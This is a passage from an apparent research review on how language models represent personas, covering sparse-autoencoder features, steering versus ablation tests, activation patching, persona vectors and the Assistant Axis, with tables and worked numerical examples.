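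A stricter baseline is the overlap between two unrelated neutral prompts, such as the Assistant answering one question about soup and another about tax. If their graphs share as little as the pirate's and the teacher's do, there is no evidence that the personas add to the difference. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses a related control to find which paragraph of a system prompt a reply depends on. It repeats the analysis with a neutral request to write a few sentences to the reader, then subtracts that result from the original. This raised the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution in every case. The same subtraction could show how much a reply depends on the sentence that assigns a persona.

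The most important baseline is a comparison between two measurements of the same persona. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides a good example of this, although it studies language models that rate texts. It compares circuits made of connections between model components under several conditions.

| Circuits compared | Jaccard similarity of edges |
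|---|---|
| The same task, with the data split in half | 65–80% |
| Different but related rating tasks | 24–49% |
| Random edges | 0.7–5% |

Rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as splitting the data did. Renaming the labels in the prompt as well reduced the overlap between circuits by another 10 to 25 percentage points, and in the worst case made circuits for the same task look like circuits for two different tasks. Components were more stable than connections, and their overlap stayed above 45% in every comparison.

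The equivalent for personas would be to compare the pirate's graphs from two halves of the questions, then from two prompts, "You are a pirate" and "Respond as a pirate". Murugan's similarity of 0.213 would indicate almost no specialisation if two versions of the same pirate scored 0.25, but substantial specialisation if they scored 0.7.

### Combining several prompts

The pirate's two halves might overlap very little if researchers compare single graphs. When Palit and colleagues compared graphs for truthfulness with graphs for reasoning, the Jaccard similarity stayed below 0.07 at every combination of layers, which they say is well within the low overlap they found among graphs for one concept. Yet the features that best predicted each probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature across 100 prompts. A core set of features can therefore recur across prompts even when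 individual graphs overlap little.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating factual knowledge, shows how to pool graphs before comparing them. It keeps the fact fixed and varies the wording. Because token positions change with the wording, it adds up a feature's scores over all positions and treats the feature as one item. It divides the total by the prompt's median score, so that no single prompt dominates, and discards features that change in opposite directions on different prompts. Then it combines the scores with a power mean:

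pooled score = (average of Φ^ρ over the prompts)^(1/ρ)

where Φ is the feature's score on one prompt. With ρ = ½, the result favours features that recur. With ρ = 2, it favours features with a large score on any one prompt. For example, a feature that scores 1 on each of four prompts has a pooled score of 1 either way. A feature that scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the others gets 0.25 with ρ = ½ and 2 with ρ = 2. Since a persona is a speaker whose traits persist, ρ = ½ seems the better choice. Someone looking for a trait that shows only when the user insults the pirate would want ρ = 2.

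### The Assistant, four roles and story characters

Danilov and colleagues compare lists of features instead of graphs, but they control for some of these problems. The Assistant and the four personas answered mostly the same messages, and many of the features come from tokens before the reply.

Danilov and colleagues count a feature as present in a setting if its mean activation there is at least half of its largest mean activation in any setting. They state the rule in terms of shares of the total mean activation, which is equivalent because the total is the same for every setting.

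Feature 133, one of the two behind Immersive Simulation Mode, illustrates the rule. Its highest activation in each reply, averaged over replies, is 341 for Jamy the janitor, 225 for the robot, 210 for Poppy the dog, 91 for Jane the teacher and 3 for the Assistant. The cut-off is half the maximum, or 170, so the feature counts as absent for Jane even though it is active in 45% of her replies. With a cut-off of a quarter of the maximum, or 85, all four personas would share the feature. These figures are only illustrative, because the actual comparison uses activations at the selected tokens.

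They obtained the following counts, which leave out features that are most active at "you".

| Layer | Features compared | Present in Assistant and Roleplay | Present in Assistant and Story | Present in Roleplay and Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 101 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| 17 | 206 | 44 | 7 | 14 |
| 22 | 188 | 24 | 4 | 7 |

The Assistant thus shares far more features with the roles than with story characters. The pattern was even clearer in Llama 3.1 8B, where Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with Roleplay but only 0, 2 and 4 with Story.

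The entropy filter partly explains the tiny overlap between Assistant and Story. It removes features that are equally common everywhere, so most of the features the two might share were already gone. It is fairer to compare the Assistant and Roleplay overlap with the Roleplay and Story overlap, because the filter treats a feature missing only from Story the same way as one missing only from the Assistant. Roleplay and Story share 7, 14 and 7 features, which is still far fewer than Assistant and Roleplay share.

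But the topics aren't matched in that comparison, because only the Story messages are requests for fiction. Danilov and colleagues also used different characters in the stories, so that features for a particular character wouldn't inflate the overlap. A story in which Jamy answers the same customers would be a useful addition. If he still lacked the Assistant's features, the difference would be due to narration and not to the cast or the conversation.

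### A common core that shrinks with depth

Danilov and colleagues apply the same presence rule to the Assistant and each persona separately.

| Model and layer | Features kept | Present for all four personas | Also present for the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | 108 | 34 | 24 |
| Gemma, layer 17 | 225 | 30 | 20 |
| Gemma, layer 22 | 196 | 12 | 9 |
| Llama, layer 7 | 274 | 57 | 45 |
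| Llama, layer 15 | 314 | 38 | 17 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 417 | 22 | 10 |

The number of features shared by all five speakers falls from 24 to 9 in Gemma and from 45 to 10 in Llama. This is consistent with the rise in Tone and Concept features after layer 9.

The core of features that all four personas share would shrink somewhat by chance, because each speaker has a smaller fraction of the features at later layers. In Gemma, a given speaker has 53–58% of the features at layer 9 but only 26–35% at layer 22. If the Assistant had no special connection with the personas, it should have about the same percentage of the core. It has 71% of the core at layer 9 and 75% at layer 22, so the evidence that the Assistant belongs with the personas is stronger at layer 22, even though the core is smaller. But the core has only 12 features at that layer, so a few borderline cases could change the result,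 and in Llama the Assistant has just 45% of the shared features at the last layer examined.

Danilov and colleagues make a similar correction for individual personas. They divide the fraction of features present for both the Assistant and a persona by the fraction expected if the two were independent. At layer 9 this ratio is between 0.90 and 1.22, so the overlap between the Assistant and any one persona is close to chance. By layer 22 it ranges from 0.55 to 1.64. Jane has the highest ratio at every layer.

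The ranking depends on which features one counts. Among tone and concept features at layer 22, Jane's ratio is 2.03 and the robot's is 0.37, the lowest of the four. But the features that produce the Assistant's traits and identity are strongest in the robot. A single similarity score for each pair would not show that the Assistant speaks like a kind teacher but describes itself like a robot.

A feature that all five speakers share also isn't necessarily part of the Assistant's character, since it might control punctuation. The claim that personas keep an Assistant core depends more on the small group of Assistant-inducing features described earlier.

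### Do these findings conflict with specialised circuits?

The two findings are compatible, although Murugan emphasises how little the personas share and Danilov and colleagues emphasise what the personas keep. With a Jaccard similarity of 0.213, about a third of each persona's features could belong to a common core. In the Gemma 3 data, the similarity between Assistant and Roleplay must be at least 0.30, 0.21 and 0.13 at the three layers, because the union can't be larger than the number of features compared. These minimums come from a heavily filtered list, but they show that personas can have a shared core without a high overall similarity.

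The studies also examine different depths of the models. Layer 22 is only about two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, whereas Murugan's signature features are mostly more than four fifths of the way through Gemma 2 2B. Danilov and colleagues stop near the point where Cintas and colleagues begin to find large differences. Personas may well share much of their early processing, keep some Assistant features through the middle layers, and differ most near the output.

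The more substantial disagreement may be about what the personas share. Murugan's abstract describes the common foundation as language processing, while Danilov and colleagues argue that it includes the Assistant's traits. Both could be right, especially if Murugan used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has had no post-training to give it an Assistant persona. Running the comparison on the chat version, with the default Assistant added to the eight personas, would show whether the features all nine share include any of the Assistant's traits.

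## Testing whether the features cause the persona

Even a feature that appears only in the pirate's graphs may do nothing to make the model talk like a pirate. To find out, researchers change the feature and see how the replies change. A feature is sufficient for a persona if adding it brings out the persona where it would otherwise be absent. It is necessary if removing it makes the persona disappear where it would otherwise be present. If r is the share of replies in the pirate's voice, the two effects are

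sufficiency effect = r(Assistant with the feature added) − r(Assistant)

necessity effect = r(pirate) − r(pirate with the feature removed)

Ablation and steering results both depend on the conditions of the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary for the inputs tested, but not for others, where another feature might compensate. It treats steering as evidence that a feature is sufficient in one context, because adding a direction can bypass the computation that normally activates the feature. So even if steering a feature makes the Assistant say "Arr", the instruction "You are a pirate" may work through other features. Most causal results for personas so far, including those for GPT-4o's toxic persona and Haiku's preschool student, come from steering.

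### Which intervention tests which claim

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What a clear effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive steering | Adds a fixed multiple of the direction while the Assistant answers | Sufficiency |
| Ablation | Sets the feature to zero or its average while the persona answers | Necessity of this feature |
| Joint ablation | Does the same to several features at once | Necessity of the group |
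| Negative steering | Subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction | Sensitivity to the direction, but not necessity |
| Intervention on an edge | Removes one feature's influence on one other feature | The connection between them |

Researchers use the word "suppression" for both ablation and negative steering, but the two differ. Suppose a "pirate talk" feature has an activation of 2 at "Arr" and 0 at "the", and its direction has length 1. Ablation subtracts 2 at "Arr" and nothing at "the". Steering with a strength of −4 subtracts 4 at both, which leaves the equivalent of −2 and −4. Feature activations can't be negative, so steering does more than remove the feature at either token. The model may stop talking like a pirate because steering pushed it towards something else, such as legal prose.

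The amount of steering also affects what the test measures. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) steers at the last token of the prompt by only a quarter of the feature's standard deviation at that token, which measures how the model responds close to its normal state. Danilov and colleagues steer at every token by twice the feature's peak activation, which shows what the model does far outside that state.

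Danilov and colleagues deliberately chose steering over ablation. Ablating one feature understates its role, both because features split and because the same information can be available to the model at several tokens, so the model can rebuild at one token what the researcher removed at another. This is a good reason to steer when looking for candidates, but negative steering still doesn't test whether a feature is necessary. Researchers can test necessity despite splitting by ablating larger and larger groups of similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar features also improves steering, as one would expect if each carries only part of the effect.

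The earlier pirate example tested a connection by suppressing "told to be a pirate" while holding "pirate talk" fixed. In the reverse check, the researcher leaves "told to be a pirate" unchanged but sets "pirate talk" to the value it takes when "told to be a pirate" is absent. If "Arr" becomes as unlikely as it does without "told to be a pirate", the influence passes through "pirate talk". Both checks include any influence that reaches "pirate talk" through features in between. To test only the direct edge, the researcher has to hold those features fixed as well.

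### Setting up a fair test

The researcher should choose features and steering strengths on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. The second set should vary in topic and role, because a feature's effects can depend on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes "value-like" features, which carry much the same information across contexts, from "pointer-like" features, which keep the same function while the information they carry changes. A feature for "talk like the character in the system prompt" would be pointer-like. If the researcher tested it only on pirate prompts, they could not distinguish it from a feature for pirates.

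Steering strengths need to be relative to the length of the residual-stream vector, which varies widely between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B at the layers they steered, so they used strengths up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. The average length can still mislead. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 to one of length 1,577 would make it 1.18 times as long, but they found that steering made the vectors 1.57 times as long on average. They attribute the difference to the shorter vectors on reply tokens, which average about 840 in length and for which the same calculation gives 1.55.

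The sign of the direction is also worth checking. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a bug in which the code matched features regardless of sign and then always steered in the positive direction. On a test model whose feature pointed the other way, the measured effect was exactly zero, even though the feature worked.

As a control, the researcher steers with random directions that change the residual stream by the same amount. The researcher also tests the steered model on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or writing a recipe, to check that steering hasn't damaged its other abilities. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* divides the change in the target by the average change in everything else. If ablation reduces pirate replies by 60 percentage points and changes the scores on other tasks by 3 points on average, the ratio is 20. A ratio near 1 would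 mean that ablation had damaged the model generally.

Graders should see steered and unsteered replies in random order, without knowing which are which or what effect to expect. They also need a way to recognise broken text, which is surprisingly hard.

Finally, the analysis has to account for the number of features tried. If a useless feature has a 5% chance of passing, about 50 of 1,000 useless features will pass. One remedy is to compare the best feature with the best of an equally large set of random directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a similar check when selecting features by activation. They shuffled the labels on their texts 200 times and recorded the largest difference for any feature each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, while the maximum with the correct labels was 31.55. The same correction for steering would take a lot of compute, because they needed 12,000 replies to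 screen just 50 features at five strengths.

### One feature, two voices

Steering studies often test one feature at a time, at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied both the number of features and the strength, in what they call a steering grid. They studied how small chat models answer introspective questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" Each model answers these in a narrow, characteristic vocabulary, which makes the study relevant to the Assistant persona, although they didn't set out to study personas.

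One Qwen feature was most active on replies with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so the researchers labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about its identity and sampled 12 replies to each question at each of five steering strengths. In the table, diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to unsteered replies. A reply counts as intact if its diversity is high enough and it never repeats a sequence of five words.

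| Strength | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies flagged by the usual detector | Diversity | Intact replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 | 93% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 13% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Adding a disclaimer feature removed disclaimers, when it should have produced more. At +500, the model took on a contemplative voice instead. When asked whether it was sentient, it answered that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000, it got stuck repeating phrases in this voice.

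The result on Qwen is weaker than the disclaimer rates suggest, since only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were intact. The Gemma result is much cleaner. Subtracting a similar disclaimer feature at a strength of 200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of replies and raised the share written as "we" from 6% to 100%. Diversity was 0.98 and 89% of the replies were intact, so the "we" voice was as coherent as the original one.

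A change of voice like this is easy to confuse with incoherent output. Another Qwen feature for metaphysical questions also seemed to lose its effect at +1000, but 89% of those replies were word loops or nonsense. A third feature, for humans creating art, increased philosophical vocabulary up to +500 and then levelled off, as a simple account of steering would predict. The researchers then screened the 50 features most specific to introspective replies. Their rule flagged one as having a second voice, but its replies were only words separated by commas. They therefore don't estimate how common second voices are.

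The result may be surprising partly because the feature was poorly labelled. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 independently labelled the disclaimer feature from the replies where it was most active, and both described introspective reflection without mentioning disclaimers. A contemplative voice is much less surprising from a feature with that label. So the experiment is good evidence against trusting one label and one steering strength, but weaker evidence that the texts that activate a feature can't reveal its effect.

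### Three features that are harmless to suppress one at a time

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. Subtracting any one of the three from Qwen at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three produced text that kept the form of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". A strict detector found such placeholders in 7 of 72 replies, which undercounts the damage because only 11% of the replies were intact.

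Three subtractions are a larger change than one. The size of the total is the strength times the length of the summed directions, each with length 1. The cosines between the three pairs are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of the sum is

√(3 + 2(−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) = √3.656 ≈ 1.91

and the total change is 1.91 × 500, or about 956. The researchers therefore compared it with 50 random directions at a strength of 1,000, which distorted the residual stream about equally. Only 6 of 2,400 replies contained placeholders, and most of those were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)".

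Five other groups of three features, matched for the size of the change and active on ordinary tasks, produced no placeholders in 360 replies. But the usual detector flagged between 8% and 54% of their replies as broken, compared with 4% for the original three. So the choice of features affected the kind of damage more clearly than the amount.

The evidence is mixed on whether subtracting features together has an effect beyond the total size of the subtraction. Subtracting only the philosophy feature at 1,000, to match the total size of the joint subtraction, gave placeholders in 1 of 90 replies, but the confidence intervals for the single and joint results overlap slightly. In Llama, subtracting three features together broke 21% of ordinary replies. Subtracting one of them alone broke none at the same strength, but 12.5% when its strength was raised to match the total size, so size probably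 accounts for much of the joint effect in Llama.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three Qwen features are jointly necessary for writing grounded text. Their intervention doesn't establish this, because they subtracted fixed amounts instead of setting the features to zero. Zeroing them would probably change a recipe very little, since they were chosen for being much more active on introspective replies than on recipes. The experiment shows that the model tolerates each subtraction alone but not all three together. It doesn't show that recipes normally depend on features for philosophy and wonder.

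Similarly, subtracting five pirate features may remove the pirate persona, but this counts as evidence for the features' role only if the model can still write a recipe. The label "pirate feature" is incomplete if the feature produces a pirate at one strength and a preacher at another. Researchers should report the range of strengths over which the label holds and whether they tested the feature alone or in a group.

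### Broken text that passes the usual checks

The detector in the table above flags replies that are shorter than 20 characters, repeat one word at least six times in a row, or contain a long run of the same character. It can miss text that has collapsed into a few repeated phrases. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added all three features to Qwen at +500, the detector flagged none of the replies to ordinary tasks, although diversity had fallen to 0.35 and none of the replies were intact.

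Another common check is how well the original model predicts the steered text. When used to test a persona, it tends to reject real changes of character and accept broken text, because repetition is easier to predict than a new voice. The comma-separated words from the 50-feature screen passed, with a loss only 1.3 times that of normal text, while the contemplative voice failed at 6.8 times.

Diversity is also an imperfect check. A pirate who says "Arr" in every sentence would score lower than the Assistant, so it makes more sense to compare the pirate's replies with those of a prompted pirate. Diversity also missed some word loops that the three rules caught. The two checks complement each other, but human readers still need to look at a sample. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used language models as graders and hadn't calibrated their thresholds against human ratings.

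### Steering compared with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines beat SAEs at steering models, and that prompting worked best. One might expect SAEs to beat these cruder methods if their features were the model's own controls for its behaviour. In the benchmark, a model follows an instruction while a steering method makes it bring in a concept. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

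Jørgensen and Hansen argue that badly chosen features were largely to blame. The earlier study relied on labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had tagged by topic, and looked for features whose activity best predicted each tag. They also tuned the strength separately for each feature.

Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, for several of the site's forums. It still didn't match prompting. Steering also worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B, so the result may depend on the model or its dictionary. The paper's evidence better supports the claim that the earlier test underestimated SAEs than the title's claim that they "can outperform simple baselines".

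A 1 on one criterion lowers the final score only moderately, but a 0 on any criterion makes it 0. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model steered with an alcohol feature answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. This earned 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the other two criteria, so the final score was 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5 out of 2. Steering with an ornithology feature turned Walt Disney's biography into the life of a small bird, but the grader gave it 0 for the concept, so the final score was 0.

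Removing the method's filter for features with a strong effect on the output made only a modest difference, which is encouraging for feature labels. For topics, then, knowing when a feature is active predicted its effect rather well. Personas may be harder, since a trait like deference lacks the distinctive vocabulary of a topic like baseball. A weak steering score also wouldn't rule out a feature's role in a persona, because models are trained extensively to follow prompts but not to respond to altered activations. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage", useful for research but less so for products.

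### Steering personality traits

Courtis and Hu (2026) come closer to testing personas in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*. They steered an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek towards each of the "Big Five" personality traits. They added the features that were more active on texts that express the trait strongly and subtracted those more active on texts that express it weakly. They used a grid search to choose the number of features and the steering strength. Language models and people then read pairs of journal entries, one generated with steering and one without, and picked the entry that showed more of the trait.

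| Trait | Reliably recognised by language models | Reliably recognised by people |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

A case counted as correct only when judges picked the steered text more than 80% of the time, so these figures can't be compared with the 50% that guessing would give for a simple success rate. Many of the remaining cases were uncertain rather than wrong. The low figure for openness therefore means that the effect of steering was hard to see, not that it was reversed.

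The results support sufficiency for at least conscientiousness and neuroticism, but it isn't clear that the features represent traits. The journal steered towards conscientiousness describes sitting over coffee with "spreadsheets and spreadsheets". A feature for office work could produce this, and the judges' definition of conscientiousness included work-related experiences. Steering along random directions and journals about work by a careless person would have been useful controls.

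Openness worked best with 25 added features, while extraversion needed only 9 added and 4 subtracted. Courtis and Hu suggest that extraversion has a more compact representation, but these numbers also depend on how the SAE divides each trait into features and on the score the search maximised. Coherence dropped sharply above a steering strength of about 20, so increasing the strength couldn't make up for a weak effect. Courtis and Hu also couldn't compare steered personalities directly with prompted ones, so it is unclear whether the two use the same features.

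### How the effects of several features combine

A persona probably involves many features, which would be easier to test if their effects added up. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how often feature effects add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token, removed a random subset and recorded the change in the language model's output. After repeating this with 256 subsets, they fitted one model that gives each feature its own effect and another that also gives each pair an effect. They tested both on 128 new subsets.

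Their measure of interaction is the share of the variation that the best sum of individual effects can't explain. Suppose either of two features is enough to produce the pirate persona. The pirate score is 1 if at least one of them remains and 0 if neither does. Over the four combinations, the average score is 0.75 and the variance is 0.1875. The best additive model predicts 0.25 with neither feature, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. The unexplained share is 0.0625 / 0.1875, or one third. Ablating either feature alone would not change the score, even though the two features together completely determine it.

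Real features combined more simply than this when the researchers removed them. Across 18 combinations of models and behaviours, the additive model ranked new subsets almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.978. Including pairs raised this to 0.996 and helped in every case. Steering was much less additive. With 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B and a set of exam questions, the additive model had a correlation of 0.587. Including pairs raised it to 0.779, which left 39% of the variation unexplained.

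The behaviours were tasks like copying, grammar and recalling facts, and the removals affected one token. A persona lasts over a whole reply, where one feature can change the words that activate the next, so interactions between features may well be stronger. Testing pairs is feasible for a short list of features. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, and the researchers estimated the effects of all of them from a few hundred subsets. With thousands of candidates, researchers would have to shorten the list first.

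### A verdict on an invented feature

Suppose a researcher tests "pirate talk" on 200 new questions and 200 sums per condition, with blind grading. Strengths are fractions of the average length of the residual-stream vector, and diversity is measured relative to unmodified replies under the same system prompt. All numbers are invented.

| System prompt | Intervention | Pirate replies | Diversity | Correct sums |
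|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 1 | 92% |
| None | "Pirate talk" added at 0.3 | 81% | 0.96 | 90% |
| None | Most pirate-like of 50 random directions at 0.3 | 2% | 0.94 | 90% |
| None | "Pirate talk" added at 0.6 | 35% | 0.41 | 38% |
| Pirate | None | 97% | 1 | 91% |
| Pirate | "Pirate talk" subtracted at 0.3 | 20% | 0.88 | 84% |
| Pirate | "Pirate talk" ablated | 94% | 0.99 | 91% |
| Pirate | "The sea" and "archaic English" ablated | 71% | 0.98 | 90% |
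| Pirate | All three ablated | 38% | 0.97 | 90% |
| Pirate | Three unrelated active features ablated | 96% | 0.98 | 90% |

The feature passes the sufficiency test at a strength of 0.3. It makes 81% of the Assistant's replies sound like a pirate's, far more than any random direction does, and the model can still do addition. The text breaks down at 0.6, so the claim of sufficiency doesn't cover that strength.

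The feature fails the necessity test. Ablating it lowers the share of pirate replies by only three percentage points, or 6 replies in 200. The standard error of that difference is about two points, so the true effect could be zero. The fall to 20% under negative steering isn't strong evidence of necessity, because the subtraction pushes the model well past the point where the feature is absent.

The group results suggest why ablating "pirate talk" alone had so little effect. Ablating all three features leaves 38% of replies in the pirate's voice. If the effects of ablating "pirate talk" (3 points) and the other two features (26 points) added up, 68% would remain. With the other two ablated, removing "pirate talk" lowers the share by 33 points, so it does contribute to the prompted pirate, but the others normally compensate for its loss. The remaining 38% must come from features that the researcher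 hasn't found or from whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The researcher can report that steering with the "pirate talk" feature at moderate strength is enough to make the Assistant speak like a pirate, and that it is one of several overlapping features the model relies on when prompted to be a pirate. To show that this group of features is specific to the pirate, they would still have to ablate it under the old sailor's prompt, where the "the sea" feature probably matters just as much.

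## Cross-checking with methods that need no sparse autoencoder

A feature can pass every causal test and still be shaped by the SAE it came from. If an SAE leaves half of the pirate's manner in its reconstruction error, a second SAE trained in the same way probably will too. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues add in *Steering at the Source* (2026) that SAE features often respond to single tokens or their immediate surroundings, which makes it harder to capture something that persists over a whole reply.

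Suppose an SAE search picks the wrong layers for a persona in 20% of cases: 15% from a weakness that all SAE searches share and 5% from an accident of training. A second SAE search would repeat the shared errors, so comparing the two could expose at most a quarter of the first search's mistakes. If a different kind of method is also wrong in 20% of cases, but for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong in only 4%.

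In practice, the reasons these methods go wrong are always partly related. Most of the methods below compare text that models read or write for different personas, so if the pirate prompts always lead to talk of ships, each method can detect the topic of ships instead of the pirate persona. Researchers also reuse settings from other studies. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steers OLMo-3-7B only at layers 16 and 20, because earlier work had found mid-to-late layers most effective. Successful steering at those layers therefore adds little evidence about where personas are located in the model.

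### Copying activations from one persona to another

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ only in the persona, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. The method needs no dictionary, and attention patterns in later layers can respond to the change.

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) used activation patching to study how a persona affects answers to exam questions. They told Llama 3.2 1B, a chat model with 16 layers, that it was one of 16 kinds of student, such as an "Asian student" or a "good student". These prompts differ by only one token. The questions came from MMLU, a set of 14,024 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each of ten pairs of personas, they took the questions that the model answered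 correctly as the first persona and wrongly as the second, then patched activations from the correct run into the wrong one.

They measured the effect as

Δ = (change in the logit of the correct answer) − (average change in the logits of all four answers)

If patching raises the correct answer's logit by 0.8 and leaves the other three unchanged, the average change is 0.2 and Δ is 0.6. If it instead lowers the logit of each wrong answer by 0.8 and leaves the correct answer's unchanged, the average change is −0.6 and Δ is again 0.6. The measure therefore also detects components that help by making wrong answers less likely.

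MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had large effects for all ten pairs. At the first MLP layer, patching only the persona token had almost as much effect as patching every token, but at later MLP layers it had little or no effect. Poonia and Jain also measured each MLP's direct effect by swapping its contribution just before the final normalisation, which leaves the layers in between unchanged, and found that only the last MLP layers had any. They conclude that the early MLPs turn the persona word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use.

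Their most useful result for persona graphs is about individual attention heads. Five of the influential heads consistently attended more to the persona token when it named a racial identity. When the researchers replaced the early MLP activations with those for a student described by a good or bad quality, these heads attended much less to that token. An ordinary attribution graph can't show this because it freezes attention.

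On average, students with negative descriptions gave the correct answer a probability only 0.27 percentage points lower than students with positive ones. The questions whose answers changed were probably close calls, so the patching results may mostly describe how the model chooses between answers it rates almost equally. Patching one token at the first MLP layer does nearly as much as patching all of them, which is unsurprising because the two runs barely differ at the other tokens by that point. But the original persona word is still in the residual stream after the patch, so the result suggests that later layers rely on what the MLP adds to it.

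The pair "good" and "sharp" had a noticeably smaller effect than other pairs, as expected for near-synonyms. The pattern was similar in a 3-billion-parameter Llama, while a small Qwen model also depended on MLP layer 18 and attention layer 1. All the answers were single letters, so the study shows how a persona word affects the model's choice of answer, but not how it affects the model's voice.

Patching can test whether a connection shown in a persona circuit is real. If a graph shows "pirate" influencing "Arr" through the last token before the reply, replacing the activations at that token with those from a run with a teacher persona should make "Arr" less likely. If it doesn't, the graph has the wrong route or the model has another one. Copying the pirate activations into the teacher run tests whether they are sufficient to make "Arr" likely, as in Poonia and Jain's experiment.

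### One direction for a whole trait

SAEs divide a persona into features, whereas a persona vector treats a trait as one direction. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Izawa and colleagues describe how it works. The model answers 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other suppresses it, which gives 200 replies. The researcher averages the residual stream over all the tokens of each reply and subtracts:

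v = (mean for replies with the trait) − (mean for replies without it)

The vector contains every average difference between the two sets of replies, however many features that involves. It can therefore reveal differences that an SAE search missed, but it also includes differences in vocabulary.

Suppose a researcher has a list of candidate pirate features and a separately computed pirate vector of length 10. If the best combination of the features' directions leaves a remainder of length 6, the features account for 1 − 36/100 = 64% of the vector's squared length. The other 36% is either part of the persona that the search missed or something irrelevant in the vector. Steering with only the remainder would help tell which, because if the Assistant still starts to sound like a pirate, the list is incomplete.

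Izawa and colleagues used persona vectors to find where in the model a trait arises. They computed a vector for each of six personas at the input and output of every attention and MLP layer. The personas were evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a chronically helpless "loser". In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector's direction in the residual stream changes gradually at first, turns sharply after attention layer 20 and then stays much the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sharp turn occurs at layer 14. Steering the output of these attention layers greatly strengthened the trait, while steering the output of MLPs had little effect.

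They then scored each head by how much its output contributed to the persona vector of its attention layer. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. To test whether the high-scoring heads were necessary, they prompted Qwen to express a trait and set those in layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero, one after another. The trait scores fell sharply, but the text stayed coherent and MMLU scores were stable. Removing random heads, or the top heads in two layers where steering had little effect, barely changed the trait.

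These heads are necessary for persona expression in this setting, but they aren't persona-specific. This is consistent with one general route for role-play, with personas differing only in the information that passes along it. These results would be a reason to doubt attribution graphs that showed two personas using entirely different heads. But all six personas came from the same kind of system prompt, and the result may not hold in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

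Steering only these heads also did less damage to the text. For the humorous persona in Qwen, steering the heads could reach an average trait score of 60.7 while coherence stayed above 80 out of 100, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. For most personas, steering the residual stream changed MMLU scores by less than 0.5% even when the replies had stopped making sense, so a knowledge test is a poor way to check that a steered persona is still coherent.

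### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues computed a direction for the default persona instead of a trait. They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B five system prompts for each of 275 roles, with 240 questions per prompt. For each role, they averaged the residual stream activations over the replies in which the model took on the role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages vary most. Along the leading direction, fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards lie at one end and consultants and evaluators at the other, with the default Assistant close to the consultants. The roles' positions are similar across all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

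The Assistant Axis is simpler to compute. It is the Assistant's average activation minus the average activation over all the roles the model fully played. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the leading direction is above 0.71 in each model.

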